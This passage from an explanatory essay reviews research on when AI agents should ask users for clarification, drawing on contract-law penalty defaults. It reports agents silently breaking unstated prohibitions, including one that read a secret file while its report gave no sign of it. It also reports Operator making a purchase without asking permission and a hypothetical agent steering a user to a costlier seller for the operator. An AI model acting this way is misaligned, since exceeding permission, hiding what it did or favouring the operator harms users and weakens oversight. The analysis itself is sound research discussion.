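| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked 62 fewer questions and scored 6.6 points lower when told that the user was very busy than when told nothing about the user's availability. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 80 more questions but scored only 2.3 points higher. The most useful questions therefore seem to be among those the agent asks even when it is reluctant to interrupt. However, the simulated user always had the answer. A real user may take an hour to reply, or may never have thought about the matter.

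The agent also asked fewer questions when it didn't need the answer. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when it could reliably infer the information and the user was very busy. The difference reflects both the need for the information and what the agent had been told about the user, so it shows only roughly how well the agent could tell a serious gap from a harmless one.

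### Limits the user forgot to mention

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how agents behaved on complete and incomplete versions of the same task. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files were off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, each with four "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it sees. Agents could ask questions, but nobody replied.

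An attempt counted as a success only if the agent finished the intended task and met every intended constraint, including any the instructions left out.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 32% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% | 12% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 16% |
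| Constraints ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% | 6% |
| Constraints missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

With complete instructions, the agents finished 77% of the time and nearly always kept to the constraints.

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, the hardest gap to overlook, and less than half as often when the goal was ambiguous. Similarly, Pu and colleagues observed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail altogether may have made the gap easier to notice.

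For one combination of model and harness, Huang and colleagues counted how often the agent asked a question and left the task unfinished without breaking any constraint. It did this in 0.7% of attempts when the instructions were complete, 39% when the goal was missing, and none when the constraints were missing. When the goal was missing, the agent was just as likely to leave the task unfinished without asking anything.

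Missing constraints were the worst case because nothing seemed to go wrong. Agents finished slightly more often than they did with complete instructions, but every finished attempt broke a constraint. In a task that involved writing a report from a website's access logs, one agent given ambiguous constraints opened a file containing secret material. Its report was identical to those written by agents that had not opened the file, so a user who checked only the report would not have noticed.

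The zero in the table is partly due to the scoring, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't seen, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the rules. But users forget to state such rules in real life too, and an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no particular reason to ask.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start.

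On that assumption, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The second gain is small because agents rarely asked when constraints were missing. About 65% of the attempts in which they did ask would have succeeded.

Pu and colleagues got a very different result when they deleted constraints from their tool tasks. Asking raised success by between 29 and 45 percentage points. But the two studies use the word "constraint" differently. For Pu and colleagues, it is mostly a detail the agent needs to proceed, such as a budget for a flight, while for Huang and colleagues it is mostly a prohibition. An agent booking a flight may notice that it wasn't given a budget, but an agent can read a private file without noticing that nobody gave it permission.

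A user's unstated prohibition is therefore a little like the miller's stopped mill. It is hard to infer from an ordinary request, and the other side has no obvious reason to ask about it, so they may learn of it only if the person who cares about it mentions it. This does not settle whether an unwelcome default would be a good way to make users state their prohibitions.

### Getting agents to ask better questions

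How often an agent asks depends heavily on how its developers set it up. Huang and colleagues found that agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of attempts on incomplete tasks, compared with about 10% for the other three harnesses. The same DeepSeek model asked in 47% of attempts with NullClaw and 3% with another harness, OpenClaw. Agents asked far more often in Pu and colleagues' tool tasks, perhaps because they had a dedicated tool for asking and somebody to answer, though the models and tasks also differed.

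Telling a model to ask for clarification may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often settled on one reading of an unclear question and gave a confidently wrong answer. When prompted to ask, they either asked for clarification on every question or asked something too vague to be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) traces the problem to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions rather than recognize when they need more information.

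Li and colleagues therefore propose training models with two separate rewards. The first depends on whether the model was right to ask, based on a label that marks the user's question as ambiguous or clear. The second depends on how useful the user's reply was. A fixed copy of a model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the reply, and the reward grows with the increase. A vague clarifying question brings little reward because the reply to it hardly changes the estimate.

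Tests can create the same incentives. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks gives developers little reason to discourage needless questions, and one that counts only questions would reward an agent for asking too many. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the HiL-Bench benchmark penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to consult a person when they should.

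## Should an AI system use an unwelcome default to make people clarify?

Users forget to mention some prohibitions, and agents seldom ask about them. A penalty default is one possible remedy. If an agent did something unwelcome whenever its instructions left a gap, users might learn to say more. None of the experiments below tested this idea directly, so the conclusions about design are inferred from contract theory and from studies of how people respond to questions and requests for approval.

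### Instructions as incomplete contracts

The comparison between contracts and reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Designers leave gaps like this in reward functions for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. They can't foresee everything, filling in details takes effort, and they can't express some of what they want in a usable form.

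Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker hired on the same terms walks around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things. They concluded that AI systems will have to learn to read such norms. In contract law terms, they want a majoritarian default.

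They also listed withheld information among the reasons contracts are incomplete, citing Ayres and Gertner, but thought that strategic explanations "do not translate as obviously" to AI. Designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison for reward functions. It is a weaker reason when a company runs an agent for its customers, since the company and the customer may want different things.

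*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. If you tell an assistant to send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m., and don't name a carrier, the assistant may use any carrier that reasonably seems to fit. Paying UPS $95 is probably acceptable even if the post office charges $75. Paying $150 is not, and the assistant owes you the extra $50. Software can't owe money, so this way of keeping assistants careful has no direct equivalent for AI.

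### Three unwelcome defaults

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete everything in a shared folder from before 2025, but forgets to mention that the folder contains a 2023 lease that is still in force. The first three responses in the table are candidates for a penalty default, and the last two are the obvious alternatives.

| Response | What the agent does | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
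| Stop | Deletes nothing until the user lists any exceptions | Supply the list |
| Take the narrowest permitted action | Deletes only what any reading of the request would cover, such as duplicates | Ask for the rest |
| Follow the literal wording | Deletes every old file, including the lease | Mention the lease in advance |
| Ask | Asks whether to keep documents still in force | Answer |
| State an assumption and proceed | Keeps the lease, deletes the rest and says so | Read the note and object if it is wrong |

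Stopping resembles the Uniform Commercial Code's rule against enforcing a sale without a quantity. Taking the narrowest action is more like the *Hadley* limit, because the user gets a restricted service until they say more. Following the literal wording is a little like *contra proferentem*, with the user as the drafter.

The literal default is the least attractive of these. The user discovers the gap only after the lease has gone, which may lead them to give more careful instructions in future but is a harsh way to learn. The literal default also repeats the behaviour of the robot with the vase.

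Doing as little as possible is usually safer, but not always. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case delivering them matters more than protecting the vase.

Stopping works only if the agent knows what is missing or requires the same details every time, as a form does. A form suits a flight booking, which always needs a date, but it works less well for the folder, because most users have no exceptions to list and those who do may forget them again.

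### Asking before the damage is done

The comparison with contracts is weakest on timing, because an AI agent, unlike a court, can ask for clarification before it acts. If the agent notices that a quantity is missing, it can ask for one, which removes one of Ayres and Gertner's main reasons for penalty defaults such as the zero-quantity rule.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, distinguish asking what a task includes from asking for confirmation just before carrying it out. They worry that constant requests for confirmation will frustrate users, and suggest that an agent explain its understanding of the task before any step it can't reverse, so the user can correct it. Such rules help only if the agent follows them. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but Operator bought a Washington Post reporter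 a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking.

An AI agent can keep working after it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. In the model, an agent waiting for an answer can continue with any work that doesn't depend on it. The agent can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds one. An agent that stops altogether wastes this time, so stopping is a worse way to get an answer than asking, unless the delay leads people to write better instructions next time.

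However, asking questions can make people check an assistant's responses less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood and generally found that the questions took little effort. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted more responses unchanged. They accepted 52% of the responses that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39% in the other group.

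People accepted 60% of responses with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Somebody who has just said they want to fit the lock themselves may not notice that it will arrive too late. The responses also reflected the preferences people had given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal answer.

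On these figures, a question has to prevent a quarter of the agent's errors to keep the number of errors that users accept from rising. If 40% of responses are wrong and users accept 39% of those, about 16 of every 100 responses are errors that users accept. At an acceptance rate of 52%, the error rate would have to fall to 30% to give the same result.

Stating an assumption avoids the interruption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The researchers removed details such as the period or the country from the questions, or replaced technical terms with vague ones. The reports then covered less of what the full question asked for, but they found no significant fall in citation accuracy. A user who checked the sources could easily miss that the report had answered a different question.

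The agents mostly didn't recognise that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of the four conditions those reports lost more quality than reports where the agent had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps. The test also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, because no user read and corrected it. A user can easily correct an assumption that the agent states before starting a long report, but correcting one that appears only in the finished report means redoing much of the work.

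### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose a wrong guess is five times as bad as asking a question, so that the agent should ask if its guess would be wrong more than 20% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman's models were wrong about 12% of the time on three real contracts, and 40% of the time on versions rewritten to favour the other side. At 12%, guessing is on average 0.6 times as bad as asking, so the agent should proceed without asking. At 40%, guessing is twice as bad, so it should ask. If a wrong guess were 50 times as bad as asking, it should ask in both cases.

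Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general rule. The agent compares the best result it can expect now with the best result it could expect after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adopts a similar rule. A question is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said, and one that prevents only half the errors is worth half as much as one that prevents them all. At a 40% error rate, the benefit and burden of a question that prevents half the errors would both be 1.

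Dong and colleagues tried their rule with two models from 2025. One test was a guessing game that gave 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. Across all tests, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Simpler policies, such as asking until the model is 90% confident, needed different settings depending on the task and how many points each question deducted. But the rule could lead a model to ask too many questions. When each question in the guessing game deducted 0.2 points, one model scored −0.96, although it would have scored 0 by asking nothing.

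Determining *p* for a particular user is harder. Suppose 90 users in 100 want something ordinary, which the agent gets wrong 12% of the time, and 10 want something unusual, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. The average error rate is 14.8%, so an agent that has only this average should never ask.

| Whom the agent asks | Cost of questions | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 74 | 74 |
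| Everybody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the 10 unusual users | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Half the unusual users and a tenth of the ordinary ones | 14 | 58.6 | 72.6 |

Picking out the unusual users perfectly saves 10. In the last row, the agent finds only half of them and mistakes 9 ordinary users for unusual ones, which eliminates nearly all of the saving. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well when they guessed animals, but less well when they diagnosed diseases. If that is typical, agents may judge their own error rate worst on the tasks where errors do the most harm. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap also has no reason to make the calculation.

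The burden of a question also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research from 2004 and 2008 showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that people need time to recover from badly timed interruptions. Wang and colleagues add that a question also delays other agents waiting for the same person. In their simulations, a policy that accounted for this delay reduced the study's cost measure by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

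An agent may be able to avoid asking a question by searching old records, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. In Wang and colleagues' model, suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer.

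### Showing people the default

People often don't know the legal default that would penalise them, but an AI system can show its default at the moment it matters. For instance, after deleting the duplicates, an agent could report that it has left 40 other files alone because the user hasn't said whether any are still needed. The user can then change the default with a short reply.

But people may stop reading such messages. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

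A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like an effect of habit or fatigue, although people who click without reading may also be more likely to get through 50 requests.

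Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, and they also tend to be easier to judge than a bare command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the agent's requests didn't make the effects clear.

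*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. It suggests showing in each request whether the user could undo the action. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Defaulting to the narrowest action would be of little use if an agent applied each refusal to only one command.

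Presumably, a penalty default should apply rarely, and its message should describe the consequences. If the message interrupts every task, users will probably learn to dismiss it.

### "Do not ask again"

A user who is tired of questions can tell the agent to stop asking. This is a blanket opt-out, like a carrier's standard clause, so the agent learns nothing from it about the particular task. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

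People with no software background were more cautious in a short trial, at least when they set the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, and another only those a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

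The 35 people in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. But when the assistant asked about actions outside the task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%. People who had to approve everything allowed 40%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the request, but even when every rule is counted, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the third group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not test this.

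So a standing "allow" rule gives up the chance to learn about a particular task, but an "ask" rule can also fail, because it may lead to an approval that reveals no more.

Designers can make a blanket opt-out harder, as lawmakers can with what Ayres calls altering rules. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Under another set of rules, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally to do things such as send secrets outside their systems. These rules aren't penalty defaults, since they are meant to prevent harm, not to draw out information, but a designer could use the same kind of opt-out with a penalty default.

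### Facts the user would rather keep back

Users may also have good reason to leave a gap. AI developers use "operator" for a business that deploys an AI system to serve its customers, and the operator's interests can differ from those of the customers. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the operator has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. According to Riedl and Desai, OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models put the deploying platform's instructions above the user's.

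The user is in the same position as a shipper who expects a mark-up. Suppose that revealing the $500 limit would help the agent find a product worth $20 more to the user, but would also let the operator steer the user to a seller charging $25 more. The user is then $5 better off staying silent, even if typing the limit takes no effort. An unwelcome default would penalize the user for a sensible precaution, and a harsh enough penalty would lead the user to reveal information that the operator could exploit.

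Asking directly doesn't solve this problem, because the user can name a lower limit or refuse to answer. Riedl and Desai instead propose training agents to be loyal to the user, as agency law requires of human agents. If that worked, users would have less reason to stay silent. Their example is hypothetical, and they don't measure how often users hold information back.

### Which users should have to speak?

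The designer still has to choose whom the default should inconvenience. Suppose 100 users each ask an agent to delete the old files in a folder, and ten of them need to keep one of those files. Answering a question or giving an extra instruction counts as a loss of 1. The table compares the total losses when a wrongly deleted file counts as a loss of 5 and when it counts as 50.

| What the agent does | What users do | Total if an error costs 5 | Total if an error costs 50 |
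|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything old | The 10 mention the file in advance | 10 | 10 |
| Deletes everything old | Nobody says anything | 50 | 500 |
| Deletes only duplicates | The 90 ask for the rest | 90 | 90 |
| Deletes only duplicates | All 100 approve the rest by habit | 150 | 600 |
| Asks everybody first | All 100 answer carefully | 100 | 100 |

The first row would be the preferred outcome under Bebchuk and Shavell's model, with only the smaller group speaking. But the 10 have to remember the file before anything has gone wrong. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. An owner may think it obvious that nobody should delete a lease still in force. The agent therefore can't infer from silence that the user has nothing to protect, whereas a carrier can make that inference under *Hadley*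 if shippers know the rule.

The narrow default puts the burden on the 90 users who want more done. Most users dislike it, so it is a penalty default in the strict sense, but those users are also the ones likely to notice, because they can see that the old files are still there. When each error causes a loss of 50, the narrow default leads to a smaller total loss than deleting everything if more than about one in six of the 10 would forget to speak. When the loss is 5, it never does, even if all 10 forget. Its main advantage over a question is that it works even if the agent doesn't notice that a particular file is important.

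That advantage disappears if the user gives permission without thinking, as in the fourth row. The agent should therefore show which files it has left alone and let the user approve deleting only some of them, because a single "delete the rest" button makes it easy for the 10 to press it along with the 90. This too is an inference, which researchers could test by giving different groups of users different defaults and counting the files they later wanted back.

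An operator can run such a test more easily than a drafting committee can, because it sees the sessions where users changed the default as well as those that ended in a complaint. It would have to interpret the results carefully, though, because if 90% of users approve the wider deletion, most of them may have wanted it or most may not have read the message.

It may be simpler to make mistakes less harmful. If the agent keeps old files in a bin for a month instead of deleting them immediately, the loss from a wrong guess might fall from 50 to 5. Clearing the whole folder then causes a total loss of 50 even if nobody says anything, which is less than the loss from either the narrow default or asking every user. A bin can't undo sending a message or reading a private file, so those are better places to try the narrow default.
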